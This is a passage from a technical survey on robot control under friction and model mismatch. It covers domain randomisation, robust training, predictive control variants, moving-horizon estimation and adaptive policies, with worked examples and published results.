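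*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a controller designed for an estimated model fails to stabilise the true system. Without control, the true system multiplies its state by 1.05 at each step, but the engineer's estimate of this factor is 1.01. The cost function weights control effort 1,000 times as heavily as state error. The optimal gain for the estimate leaves the true state growing by about 0.8% per step. If the randomisation range includes 1.05 and nearby values, that gain has infinite average cost, so minimising the average rules it out.

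They also studied how wide the range should be. Suppose the engineer runs $N$ experiments on the plant, estimates its parameters, and randomises around the estimate. Their upper bound on the excess cost includes the term

$$2\,\operatorname{tr}(V H),$$

where $V$ is the covariance of the range and $H$ measures how sensitive the cost is to errors in each parameter. The bound therefore gets worse as the range widens, and most quickly along the parameters that matter most for control. Their proposal is to sample uniformly from the confidence region around the estimate, which shrinks as $N$ grows. The excess cost then falls in proportion to $1/N$, the best rate possible.

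Fujinami and colleagues tested controllers on a three-state linear plant. Randomised and worst-case designs both stabilised the plant with fewer experiments than controllers designed only for the estimated model. With more data, the randomised controllers improved faster than the worst-case ones. The researchers could not prove the advantage that randomisation showed when data were scarce.

The theory assumes that the true plant lies inside the range, but an unmodelled shift can move it outside. If an engineer collects data only on a warm joint, the confidence region narrows around the warm joint's friction, so more data make the range less likely to include the cold joint's friction.

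Training on several plants at once is also a harder optimisation problem. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* that gradient descent reaches the best single gain if the sampled plants are similar enough. Their method first discounts future costs heavily and then raises the discount factor towards 1, so that it doesn't need a starting gain that stabilises every sampled plant. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) analyses another algorithm for the same problem and guarantees the global optimum only under an extra condition on the shape of the cost.

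### Ranges in practice

Engineers who have measured their motors often vary friction only slightly in training. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) fitted a friction model with Coulomb, viscous, load-dependent and Stribeck terms to a servo on a pendulum test bench. The simulation used the fitted values for all 16 joints of a robot hand and varied the main friction terms by only 10% either way. The measured delay between command and motor response was 12.6 milliseconds, and training varied it much more widely, from 0 to 33 milliseconds. Modelling delay reduced the error between simulated and real joint angles from 1.14 to 0.45 degrees.

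A 10% range covers manufacturing differences between servos, but it would not have covered the industrial arm in Brescia, whose friction could be 70% higher at a cold start than when warm. Small servos may warm up differently, so the comparison is only a reason to measure their friction at more than one temperature.

*Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* tested ground friction more directly, comparing a walking policy trained at a friction coefficient of 1.0 to one trained on values from 0.6 to 1.0. On a slippery floor, the first policy fell in 3 of 10 trials and the second in none. On carpet, they performed about equally. If the two policies were equally likely to fall, the first would still account for all three falls about one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but inconclusive.

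Training over wide parameter ranges has a reputation for making robots overly cautious. *Beyond Domain Randomization* tested humanoid walking with a 15-kilogram load and on slippery ground, and found that even an adaptive policy tended to be conservative when its training range was wide. In *Too Much of a Good Thing*, a position paper from the robot maker Apptronik and the University of Texas at Austin, Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026) write that heavy randomisation has fallen out of use because of this conservatism, and that teams now rely on careful measurement of the robot instead.

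That is not true of the field as a whole, though it may be true of some humanoid companies. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) propose a replacement for domain randomisation, but still call it the most widely adopted method for moving policies from simulation to hardware.

Morgenstein and colleagues first train a walking policy on an idealised model of the Apollo humanoid with no joint friction, delay or torque limits, along with a network that predicts the robot's next pose. They then train a second policy to reproduce the predicted poses in a carefully validated simulator. Only this second policy runs on the robot, so the friction value that matters is the one in the validated simulator.

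### Training for the worst case

Instead of the average, training can target the least favourable plant in a set $\Xi$:

$$\max_\pi\; \min_{\xi\in\Xi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; \pi,\xi\right].$$

Minimising the highest cost works badly on the stopping joint. Friction helps the joint stop, so the highest cost always comes from the frictionless plant, and the worst-case gain is the best gain for that plant, 0.618. At tripled friction this gain loses 9.2%, compared with 3.9% for a policy trained only at nominal friction. Minimising the largest regret avoids this problem because regret excludes the unavoidable cost of a difficult plant. It gives a gain of 0.516, almost the same as training on the average. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* uses regret this way in its worst-case design.

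Finding the exact worst case is usually too expensive for a neural network, so two approximations became popular. Ensemble Policy Optimization (EPOpt) draws random plants as in domain randomisation, but updates the policy using only the rollouts with the lowest returns. If $R$ is the return of a rollout and $Q_\varepsilon$ is the value below which a fraction $\varepsilon$ of returns fall, the objective is

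$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le Q_\varepsilon(R)\right].$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ this is ordinary domain randomisation. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, only 24 of every 240 rollouts contribute to an update.

Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL) trains a second policy, the adversary, to push the system off course without changing its physical parameters. The adversary's reward is the negative of the first policy's reward. The two policies train in turns, and a cap on the adversary's force keeps the task possible.

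Treede compared both with a baseline trained at fixed parameters. The task was to tilt a plate so that a ball rolls to the centre and stays there. The nominal rolling friction coefficient was 0.05, and the tests varied it from 0 to 0.2, with 30 starting positions at each value. This friction acts between the ball and the plate rather than in a joint, but in either case the policy cannot observe the resistance to motion.

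The baseline worked when friction was near 0.05 and deteriorated as friction rose or fell from there, faster when it rose. The EPOpt policies were better than the baseline below 0.05, where the ball rolls easily. Above 0.05 they were slightly worse, because they tilted the plate too cautiously and the ball stopped short. RARL had the opposite pattern. At the highest friction, its best policy brought the ball within 10 centimetres of the centre, while the baseline's error was more than twice that. Below nominal friction, RARL could not get the ball close to the centre.

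The better of the two EPOpt settings was $\varepsilon = 1$, so the gain at low friction came from ordinary randomisation. After training switched to the worst tenth of rollouts, the average return fell and the return on the worst tenth did not improve. Treede suspected that this selected rollouts with difficult starting positions instead of difficult physics. With a fixed starting position, the average recovered, but the return on the worst tenth still fell.

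The sampling of rolling friction may explain some of EPOpt's caution. Treede drew the values from a normal distribution centred on 0.05, with a listed spread of 0.07, and clipped negative values to zero. If the listed spread is a standard deviation, about a quarter of the training balls had no rolling friction. Treede suggested centring the distribution above the measured friction.

RARL was sensitive to the cap on the adversary's force. With a cap of 1 newton, the policy learned nothing. A cap of 0.01 newtons gave the best results, but with 0.1 or 0.001 newtons the ball was still moving at about half a metre per second at the end, even at nominal friction. The failures on both sides of 0.01 suggest that chance in training played a part. The rolling resistance of the 0.3-kilogram ball is about 0.15 newtons, so the 0.01-newton adversary was also weak compared with the changes in friction that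 its policy later tolerated.

The thesis reports that all the policies transferred to the real robot but gives no hardware measurements. In simulation, no policy worked across the whole friction range. Treede attributes this to the network receiving only the current state, so it could not detect how much friction there was.

### Joint friction in legged robots

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy for Lenovo's six-legged Saturn Lite, which weighs 32 kilograms but has joint torques similar to those of a 12-kilogram quadruped. They first randomised rotor inertia, viscous friction and the gains of the joint controllers, but omitted the important term, static friction. The trained robot could walk backwards but fell when it walked forwards.

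Hu and colleagues then recorded the backward walking and used it to train a neural model of the motors. A policy trained with that model walked stably on flat ground but could not manage stairs. Measurements showed that friction in the joints was unexpectedly large relative to their torque. Once they included static friction in the randomisation, the robot walked satisfactorily. Randomising viscous friction over any range could not have achieved this, because viscous friction, unlike static friction, vanishes at zero speed.

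The most detailed recent measurements come from Cha and colleagues, who used TOCABI, a humanoid that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 100 kilograms. Its 100:1 gears make joint torque hard to predict from motor current. They trained a domain-randomised policy with up to 2.9 newton-metre-seconds per radian of extra joint damping, and also varied masses, ground friction, motor constants and delays.

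Cha and colleagues compared the policy trained on varied damping with two policies that never were. One trained with random forces on the joints. The other trained with extra joint torques that a small neural network computed from the robot's state. The network's weights were redrawn at random for each episode, so the torques depended on the state in a different way each time. All three policies had a memory of past observations.

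In simulation, each policy was commanded to walk at 0.8 metres per second. The table gives the average speed, in metres per second, over three training runs.

| Training method | Nominal joints | Maximum damping and friction | Added joint springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Random forces | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Random state-dependent torques | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

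With damping and friction at the top of their range, the domain-randomised policy lost 60% of its speed. The policy trained with state-dependent torques lost 13%, although its training had not varied friction as a parameter. So a policy can become robust to joint friction without training on a range of friction values, and training on such a range does not guarantee good performance at its edge.

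The domain-randomised baseline may not have been at its best. It moved slowly at nominal settings, at 0.42 metres per second, but the same paper reports a typical forward-speed error of only 0.20 for it in another nominal test at the same commanded speed. The other two methods trained half of their simulated robots without perturbations, which may have helped them walk well at nominal settings.

### Moving the boundary of failure

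A common objection to domain randomisation is that it only moves the point of failure from the edge of one parameter value to the edge of a range. Cha and colleagues show that any change in the simulator's parameters has the same effect as an extra torque on the unchanged robot. For a rise in joint friction, the extra torque is $-\Delta b\,v - \Delta c\,\operatorname{sign}(v)$, and randomising friction trains the policy against torques of this form, up to a chosen size. A real shift can fall outside this training because $\Delta b$ or $\Delta c$ is too large, or because the extra torque has another form. The springs in the table add a torque that depends on angle, which no choice of $\Delta b$ and $\Delta c$ can reproduce. With the springs, two of the three domain-randomised policies collapsed and the third made no progress.

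Performance declines gradually when a parameter that was varied in training moves slightly outside its training range. In another test, 2,048 simulated robots were commanded to walk at 0.4 metres per second. The domain-randomised policy succeeded in 94.1% of cases inside its training ranges (120 failures) and in 89.5% when several ranges were widened by 10% (216 failures). The paper describes ground friction in the wider test as being well outside the training range, but the test values, 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal, lie within the 0.6 to 1.4 that it lists for training.

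The objection therefore mostly holds for effects missing from the simulator, but it overstates the problem for larger values of effects already in it. Widening the range of training values can also be enough to reduce the error, even when that range is centred on the wrong value. Lowrey and colleagues trained a policy on masses scattered around the wrong value of 0.4 kilograms with a standard deviation of 0.03, which put the true mass two standard deviations from the centre. The error on hardware still fell from 3.4 to 2.52 centimetres, close to the 2.33 of the policy trained with the correct mass.

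Policies trained with state-dependent torques tolerate a wider range of changes, but they still degrade. With the springs added, the policy trained this way walked at less than half the commanded speed. On the real TOCABI, all three methods did about equally well on a laboratory floor. On a soft gym mat 6 centimetres thick, all the domain-randomised policies fell, while some of those trained with random forces and all of those trained with state-dependent torques got across.

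## How predictive control behaves when its model is wrong

An MPC controller computes new commands from each state it measures, so it isn't limited to a range of training states. But it uses the nominal friction value in every prediction, and an error in that value affects every plan.

### A friction error in the planning cycle

In the model of the stopping joint, friction removes a tenth of the speed at each step ($a = 0.9$). Suppose friction has tripled, so the real joint has $a = 0.7$. From a speed of 1, the controller plans the commands −0.538, −0.195 and −0.071. These commands brake the real joint too hard because the controller planned them for the modelled friction.

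| Step | Predicted speed | Real speed if the first plan runs unchanged | Real speed with replanning at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.362 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0.131 | −0.081 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.047 | −0.128 | 0.004 |

Without replanning, the joint ends up turning backwards. If $\hat v_k$ is the predicted speed and $e_k$ is the real speed minus the predicted one, then

$$e_{k+1} = 0.7\,e_k + (0.7-0.9)\,\hat v_k.$$

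The first term carries over part of the old error, and the second is the new error at each step. Friction damps the old error here, so the gap in speed peaks at 0.21 after two steps and then shrinks.

When a plant is unstable without control, earlier errors can grow. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, use an upright pendulum as an example. The gap between two predictions with the same commands but slightly different starting states can grow by a factor of up to 1.076 per 0.1-second step, or at most 4.3 over 20 steps and 27 over 45.

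Replanning starts each prediction from the measured state, which resets $e$ to zero, so only the first step's error affects the machine before the next correction. Dierking, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Do My Samples Help?*, show the benefit in a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block after a moving target. Their controller simulates thousands of random command sequences and uses the best to choose its next commands. They gave the planner wrong values for mass and friction. With 10 plans per second, tracking stayed accurate over a broad range around the true values. It got worse when the errors were extreme or the planner ran only 2 or 5 times a second. The larger search possible at 2 plans per second (75,000 sequences per plan, against 13,500 at 10) did not make up for the less frequent feedback.

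In a second task, the arm tilted a plate so that a ball followed a moving target. When the controller made 20 plans per second in simulation, errors in mass had little effect and errors in ordinary contact friction had no measurable effect. Errors in rolling friction mattered only when the value was too high, which made the simulated ball slow down when the real one would have kept rolling.

The main difficulty on the real robot was that each simulation started with the wrong ball speed. Running the simulator for 12 extra steps before each plan fixed this, and the robot then kept the ball on target for two minutes. Replanning about 40 times a second without those steps did not give stable tracking.

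### What replanning cannot repair

Replanning stops errors from building up within a plan, but it repeats the first step's error in every cycle. Suppose the joint has to hold 10 radians per second and its friction has doubled. As in the earlier speed-holding example, the joint settles below its target, here at 8.65. In each cycle after that, the controller predicts that the joint will speed up to 9.51 at the next step, then measures 8.65 again.

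Other errors do their damage before feedback can act. Suppose a joint with an inertia of 0.1 kilogram-square-metres is turning at 10 radians per second towards a mechanical stop. The motor can brake with 1 newton-metre, and the model includes another 1 newton-metre of Coulomb friction. The predicted deceleration is 20 radians per second squared, so the joint needs

$$\frac{10^2}{2\times 20} = 2.5 \text{ radians}$$

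to stop. If friction has fallen to 0.5 newton-metres, it needs 3.33 radians. A controller that minimises travel time starts to brake 2.5 radians before the stop. The next measurement shows the joint slowing too little, but the motor is already at full torque. The joint hits the stop at 5 radians per second, however often the controller replans.

The late braking also reflects a bias in optimisation. The optimiser ranks plans by predicted cost, so it favours those whose cost the model underestimates. Suppose 4,000 plans have the same true cost, and the model's errors in predicting their costs are independent and normally distributed. On average, the plan with the lowest predicted cost will look about 3.6 standard deviations better than it is. With 10 plans, the figure is 1.5. The errors caused by one wrong friction value are far from independent, so the real effect is smaller, but comparing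 more plans with a wrong model can still lead to a worse action.

### Guarantees for small errors

Nominal MPC makes no allowance for model error but often tolerates some anyway, a property called inherent robustness. The usual proof uses $V(x)$, the lowest predicted total cost from state $x$. If the model is correct, the terminal cost is suitable and each plan must end near the target, every control step lowers $V$ by at least the cost of that step. A model error puts the machine in a slightly different state from the one predicted, which changes $V$. If $V$ is continuous and the error is small enough, this change is smaller than the decrease from the step, so $V$ keeps falling until the machine is close to the target.

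In *Beyond inherent robustness*, Kuntz and Rawlings (2024) prove that predictive control with quadratic costs brings the machine exactly to its target despite model error, provided the error is small enough. The proof also requires that the target remain a resting point of the machine at every value of the parameter, and that the machine's equations have continuous derivatives.

Viscous friction meets both conditions when the joint must come to rest, because $bv$ is smooth and vanishes at zero speed. It violates the first condition when the joint must hold a constant speed, because the required torque then depends on $b$. Coulomb friction violates the second condition because $\operatorname{sign}(v)$ jumps at zero, and a real joint can stick short of its target.

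Nominal MPC can tolerate a large error in its model. In one of Kuntz and Rawlings's examples, the next state is the present state plus the command, as with the level in a storage tank. The commands have a limit and the horizon is two steps. The controller still brings the state exactly to the target when the actuator is up to 3.33 times as strong as in the model. Beyond that, the state oscillates without settling.

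They also simulated swinging a pendulum from hanging to upright. The controller's model left out a drag term proportional to speed, like viscous friction in the hinge. They report that nominal MPC handled drag coefficients of 1, 4 and 9 but broke down at 25. At 25, full motor torque turns the pendulum at no more than 0.2 radians per second, so half a turn takes over 15 seconds, and no controller could have brought it upright in the 5 seconds they plotted.

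Theory can guarantee stability in advance only for far smaller errors. Earlier bounds got worse as the horizon grew, but Moldenhauer and colleagues derive one that holds for every horizon length. For their pendulum, it guarantees stability at horizons of 45 steps or more with a mismatch of 0.0000015 relative to the size of the state and command, all of it from numerical integration. By their formulas, the guarantee ends at a mismatch below 0.00001, whereas a 1% error in the pendulum's friction coefficient would produce a mismatch of about 0.001. They acknowledge that the bounds may be fairly conservative.

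A controller can also keep a system stable but perform badly. *Characterizing Robustness in Nonlinear Optimal Control* (2026) proves that a nominal optimal controller stabilises the real system if the model is accurate enough, and treats the loss of performance as a separate problem.

Heath and Wills show in *The Inherent Robustness of Constrained Linear Model Predictive Control* that a high enough penalty on commands ensures robust stability for linear plants that are stable without control, provided that doing nothing is always an allowed plan. This penalty also makes the controller less active. McAllister and Rawlings (2021) write that the robustness nominal MPC gets from feedback alone is often sufficient in industrial applications.

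### Controllers with no margin at all

*Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) describes cases of MPC that is stable with a perfect model but can become unstable under arbitrarily small disturbances. An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), showed that this can happen when the problem includes limits on the state, or when a short horizon is combined with a constraint on where the plan must end.

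A plant with two state variables illustrates the second case. The command $u$ lies between 0 and 1, and

$$x_1^+ = x_1(1-u), \qquad x_2^+ = u\sqrt{x_1^2+x_2^2}.$$

The controller plans two steps, and every plan must end exactly at zero. If $x_1$ is not zero, the only such plan applies $u = 1$, which moves the state's whole distance from zero into $x_2$, and then $u = 0$, which removes it. If $x_1$ is exactly zero, the optimal plan applies $u = 0$ at once. With a perfect model, the state therefore reaches zero within two steps. But if a tiny disturbance makes $x_1$ nonzero after every step, the controller applies $u = 1$ every time, and the state never gets any closer to zero.

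The proof of inherent robustness fails here because $V$ jumps at $x_1 = 0$. According to Kuntz and Rawlings, Grimm and colleagues proved that a continuous $V$ is enough to rule out such behaviour. Later work obtained robustness without that condition by letting the plan end anywhere in a suitable region around the target. In *Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC*, Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright extend the result to solvers that do not find the best plan, which matters when computing time is short. Their proof needs an additional continuity assumption when there are hard limits on the state.

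Hard limits can also leave the solver unable to return a valid command. After an unexpected movement, there may be no plan that stays within the limits, as with the joint that braked too late. A common remedy is to replace the limit with a steep penalty for exceeding it. The controller then always has a plan, but the machine is no longer guaranteed to stay within the limit.

### Offset-free MPC

To remove a steady error, offset-free MPC adds an unknown constant $d$ to the model. The joint's model becomes

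$$v^+ = 0.9\,v + u + d.$$

Kuntz and Rawlings (2024), in *Offset-free model predictive control*, divide the method into estimation, target selection and regulation. For a joint that has to hold the speed $r$, each cycle has three steps:

1. The estimator compares the measured speed with the predicted one and adds a fraction of the difference, say half, to its estimate $\hat d$.
2. The target calculation finds the command that would hold $r$ in the corrected model: $u_s = 0.1r - \hat d$.
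3. The regulator plans a path from the present speed to that target. Without active constraints, this gives $u = u_s - 0.538(v-r)$.

Once the joint has settled, $\hat d$ no longer changes, so the predicted speed must equal the measured one:

$$v = 0.9v + u + \hat d.$$

Substituting the command gives

$$0.1(v-r) = -0.538(v-r),$$

which holds only if $v = r$. The real friction coefficient appears nowhere in the argument. In the example with doubled friction, $\hat d$ settles at −1, and the speed rises from 8.65 to within 1% of 10 in seven control steps.

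The estimate is correct only for that speed. The correct value is $d = -2$ at 20 radians per second and $d = +1$ at −10. If the joint suddenly has to reverse, the old estimate therefore produces a correction in the wrong direction. With $\hat d$ stuck at −1, the reversed speed would settle 27% short, twice the 13.5% shortfall with no correction. The estimator soon fixes this, but if a joint reverses often, its estimate will be wrong much of the time. Coulomb friction causes the same difficulty because it changes sign with the direction of motion.

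Stiction can also make the joint overshoot. While the joint is stuck, the estimate keeps growing until the motor breaks it free. If sliding friction is lower than static friction, the joint then moves past its target and may stick on the other side.

The argument above also assumes that the joint settles. Researchers had made this assumption for over twenty years before Kuntz and Rawlings proved the first general stability results for nonlinear offset-free MPC. Their proof requires a sufficiently small mismatch, a reliable estimator, and a steady target that keeps some distance from any limit involving the outputs.

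Offset-free MPC lies between frozen and adaptive control because it learns a correction to the motion but leaves the friction coefficient in the model unchanged. It requires little extra computation.

### Tube MPC

Tube MPC is designed to keep a machine within limits it must not exceed. It plans with the nominal model but keeps far enough from each limit to allow for the largest error the designer expects. *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation* (2023) describes the simple version as a nominal prediction plus feedback that confines the real state to a tube around that prediction.

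Suppose the joint's speed must stay at or below 10 radians per second in either direction, and its friction may be anywhere between zero and twice the nominal value. The design then has four steps:

1. Bound the model error. In one step the real speed can differ from the prediction by at most $0.1 \times 10 = 1$.
2. Choose the feedback. If $e$ is the gap between real and planned speed, the controller adds $-0.538e$ to the planned command.
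3. Compute the widest possible gap. Since $e^+ = 0.362e + w$ with $|w| \le 1$, a gap that starts at zero never exceeds $1/(1-0.362) = 1.57$.
4. Tighten the limits. The planner may use speeds only up to $10 - 1.57 = 8.43$, and it must leave 0.84 of the command range free for the feedback.

If friction vanishes, a joint with a planned speed of 8.43 settles at exactly 10, the speed limit, so the margin is no larger than necessary. But when friction is nominal, the joint runs 16% below the limit.

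The guarantee also depends on the bound being correct. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, point out that without further assumptions, no finite set of measurements can prove that a bound covers every future error. They use a linear model and treat any nonlinearity as part of the disturbance, which widens the margins. Robust designs with nonlinear models exist, but Zanon and Gros write that these typically require prohibitive computation.

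A simpler form of caution is to plan with the least favourable parameter value. Heins and Schoellig do this in *Keep it Upright* for a robot that carries loose objects on a tray. Their controller plans with the lowest friction coefficients at which the objects could still stand on the tray at rest. For joint friction, no single value is always the safe choice, because low friction is a danger when the joint has to brake, and high friction is a danger when a weak motor has to bring the joint up to speed.

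### Scenario MPC and a puck that cannot be corrected

Scenario MPC tests every candidate plan in several versions of the model. If $U$ is a sequence of commands and $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_R$ are possible sets of physical parameters, the controller solves

$$\min_U\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} J(U;\xi_r),$$

where $J$ is the predicted cost. This resembles domain randomisation, but the averaging happens while the machine runs. It multiplies the number of simulations by $R$. With a fixed amount of computing time, a controller that uses ten scenarios can consider only a tenth as many plans.

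Testing fewer plans on more scenarios can improve control. In the block-pushing task, the arm often hid the block from the camera, so Dierking and colleagues tested 600 plans on each of 16 possible block positions. In 20 trials on the real robot, this gave lower position errors than testing 9,600 plans on a single estimated position. Averaging the costs across scenarios also worked consistently better than weighting the tails of the cost distribution.

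Their third task was to strike a puck so that it stopped at a target. Once the puck has left the arm, no later command can affect it. If it slides with friction coefficient $\mu$ after leaving at speed $v$, it travels

$$D = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A planner that assumes twice the true friction therefore sends the puck twice as far as intended. On the real robot, the researchers first planned with a single friction value, either 0.01 or 0.8, and tested 4,000 candidate plans each time. The first value made the puck stop well short, and the second sent it too far.

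They then tested 400 plans on each of ten friction values between 0.01 and 0.8, spaced evenly in $1/\mu$. Over 10 trials, this improved the result only marginally. A rough calculation suggests that this is because no single strike works across such a wide range. If the planner minimises the squared miss over those ten values, its best strike is the one suited to $\mu = 0.014$. If $\mu$ is really 0.1, that strike would send the puck 14% of the required distance, compared with 10% for a strike planned for $\mu = 0.01$.

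Narrowing the range of friction values did help. After a strike, the controller compared the puck's observed path with the path predicted for each friction value, and gave more weight to the values with the more accurate predictions. Once the weight was concentrated on a few values, the controller halved the number of scenarios, doubled the number of candidate plans and drew new friction values around the weighted average. Repeating this brought the puck significantly closer to the target. The experiment does not separate the effect of better friction values from that of more candidate plans. But the planner with a single wrong friction value had 4,000 candidates and still missed by a wide margin, which suggests that most of the improvement came from estimating the friction.

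## Controllers that adjust while running

In the puck task, the robot could learn about friction only after a whole strike. With joint friction, the controller gets data at every control step, because it knows the torque it applied and can measure the joint's speed before and after.

### Friction from a torque and two speeds

One speed reading gives no information about $b$, but a torque and two successive readings do. If friction is purely viscous, rearranging the joint equation gives

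$$b = \frac{1}{v_k}\left[\tau_k - \frac{J\,(v_{k+1}-v_k)}{h}\right].$$

The bracket is the friction torque, the part of the motor torque that did not accelerate the joint. Suppose $J = 0.1$, the control step $h$ is 0.01 seconds, and the nominal $b$ is 0.5. At 10 radians per second, a torque of 5 newton-metres should hold the speed constant. If the next reading is 9.8, then

$$b = \frac{1}{10}\left[5 - \frac{0.1\times(-0.2)}{0.01}\right] = 0.7.$$

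This calculation is more sensitive to noise when the joint moves slowly. If the second reading is 0.1 radians per second too high, the result at 10 radians per second is 0.6 instead of 0.7. At 1 radian per second, the same error changes the result by 1.0, more than the coefficient itself. At rest, viscous friction has no effect to measure, and the formula divides by zero.

A controller also cannot separate viscous friction from Coulomb friction using data from one step. A friction torque of 7 newton-metres at 10 radians per second fits $b = 0.7$ with no Coulomb friction, but it also fits $b = 0.5$ with $c = 2$. A second measurement at 5 radians per second can distinguish them, since the first pair predicts 3.5 newton-metres and the second predicts 4.5.

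Inertia and friction are harder to tell apart. The speed of a coasting joint decays at the rate $b/J$, so if a payload doubles the inertia $J$ while cold grease doubles the friction coefficient $b$, the joint coasts as before. Motor torque does not always help. Under the stopping law $\tau = -Kv$, the joint slows at the rate $(b+K)/J$, and a recording of any length determines only that ratio. Estimating $b$ and $J$ separately requires a torque that is not set by the joint's speed alone, as when the target speed keeps changing.

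Control engineers call data with enough variety persistently exciting. Muntwiler, Köhler and Zeilinger (2023), in *MHE under parametric uncertainty*, give the condition for models in which the unknown parameters $\theta$ enter the next state through a term $G_k\theta$. Over every window of data, there must be a fixed $c_0 > 0$ such that

$$\sum_k G_k^\top G_k \succeq c_0 I.$$

For viscous friction alone, $G_k = -hv_k/J$, so the condition requires the sum of the squared speeds to stay above a minimum. A controller can meet this condition by deliberately adding variations to its commands, but they make the control worse.

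### Moving-horizon estimation

Moving-horizon estimation (MHE) fits the model to the last $M$ steps instead of relying on one noisy pair of speeds. For the joint, it solves

$$\min_{\hat v_0,\,b,\,w}\; W_v(\hat v_0-\bar v_0)^2 + W_b(b-\bar b)^2 + \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left[W_y(y_i-\hat v_i)^2 + W_w w_i^2\right]$$

subject to

$$\hat v_{i+1} = \hat v_i + \frac{h}{J}(\tau_i - b\hat v_i) + w_i.$$

Here $y_i$ are the measured speeds, $\hat v_i$ are the fitted speeds, and $w_i$ are the disturbances needed to explain the remaining motion. The values $\bar v_0$ and $\bar b$ are prior estimates, usually from an earlier window, and the weights $W$ set how much each source counts in the fit.

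If the speed readings are exact, the problem reduces to ordinary least squares. With $f_i$ for the friction torque at step $i$ and $\lambda$ for the weight on the prior, the solution is

$$\hat b = \frac{\lambda\bar b + \sum_i f_i v_i}{\lambda + \sum_i v_i^2}.$$

Suppose $\bar b = 0.5$, $\lambda = 100$ and the true coefficient is 0.7. One step at 10 radians per second moves the estimate to 0.6, and nine such steps move it to 0.68. Nine steps at 1 radian per second move it only to 0.52, and a joint at rest leaves it at 0.5.

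The next MPC cycle starts from the estimated speed and uses the corrected friction coefficient $\hat b$ in its prediction equation. The optimisation otherwise stays the same. Unlike the disturbance estimate in offset-free MPC, $\hat b$ applies at every speed and in both directions.

The usual prior can make estimates worse when the machine provides little information for a long time. Muntwiler and colleagues simulated a system with small constant sensor errors and an input that was zero except for one pulse every 10,000 steps. Between pulses, the sensor errors were larger than the signal, and each window passed a slightly worse parameter estimate to the next. When a pulse arrived, the bad parameter estimate caused a burst of error in the estimated state.

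Their remedy is to pull every estimate towards a fixed value instead of the previous estimate. The parameter then returns to that value when the data are uninformative, so a long rest would erase what the controller had learned about a joint's friction. Schiller and Mueller (2023), in *Nonlinear moving horizon estimation for robust state and parameter estimation*, instead monitor how informative each window of data is and update the prior only when the data are good enough. This keeps the last good estimate, though it may no longer match the joint's friction if the joint cools while it rests.

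### Estimating the wrong parameter

MHE can adjust only the parameters it is set up to estimate. Suppose it estimates only $b$, but the real change is a rise in Coulomb friction from zero to 2 newton-metres. At 1 radian per second the total friction is 2.5 newton-metres, so the fit gives $\hat b = 2.5$ and predicts this slow motion perfectly. If the joint then speeds up to 10 radians per second, the corrected model predicts 25 newton-metres of friction. The true value is 7, and the original model would have predicted 5. Until new data arrive, the adaptive controller is therefore much worse than one that keeps the original model.

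An unmodelled payload, by contrast, makes the friction estimate vary with the motion even when friction is constant. If $J$ has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 and the estimator still assumes 0.1, it counts the torque needed to accelerate the extra inertia as friction. With a true $b$ of 0.5, the estimate is 0.9 while the joint speeds up through 5 radians per second at 20 radians per second squared, and 0.1 while it brakes through the same speed at the same rate.

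Adding $c$ and $J$ to the estimated parameters fixes both examples, but estimating more parameters requires more varied motion. The designer must also know the form of the missing effect. Koryakovskiy, Kudruss and colleagues (2018), in *Model-plant mismatch compensation using reinforcement learning*, write that MHE can often handle wrong parameter values but does not easily handle structural errors, in which they include backlash, Coulomb friction and wear. Coulomb friction is a borderline case because a constant $c$ is just one more parameter, but a $c$ that varies with temperature and load requires a formula for that variation.

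### Policies with a memory

A policy that receives recent observations and actions can also recover friction from motion, because that history contains everything in the formula for $b$. Training on varied friction rewards the network for using this information, because the best torque for a stiff joint differs from the best for a loose one. The network may take the last few steps as one input, or it may be recurrent, carrying an internal summary from step to step. HistorySAC, from the double-pendulum competitions covered later, is a policy of this kind.

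Such a network has no list of parameters, but it is similarly limited to recognising effects that its training simulations contained. It also gets no more information from a joint at rest than MHE does.

Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed for a 12-kilogram quadruped, splits the learning into two stages:

1. A policy learns to walk in simulation with access to the true values of 17 quantities, including payload, motor strength and ground friction. An encoder network compresses them into eight numbers, which the policy receives along with the robot's current state and its previous action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together.
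2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to predict those eight numbers from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. This is ordinary supervised learning, because the simulator supplies the correct answers.

In the second stage, the robot walks using the module's own predictions, which are poor at first, so the training data include stumbles as well as good walking. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second and the policy issues commands 100 times a second.

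Kumar and colleagues tested several methods in simulation with parameter ranges slightly wider than those in training.

| Method | What the policy receives about the plant | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | Encoding of the true values | 76.2% |
| RMA | Eight numbers estimated from history | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | Nothing | 62.4% |
| System identification | Physical parameters estimated from history | 56.5% |
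| Further optimisation | Eight numbers tuned on new data | 41.7% |

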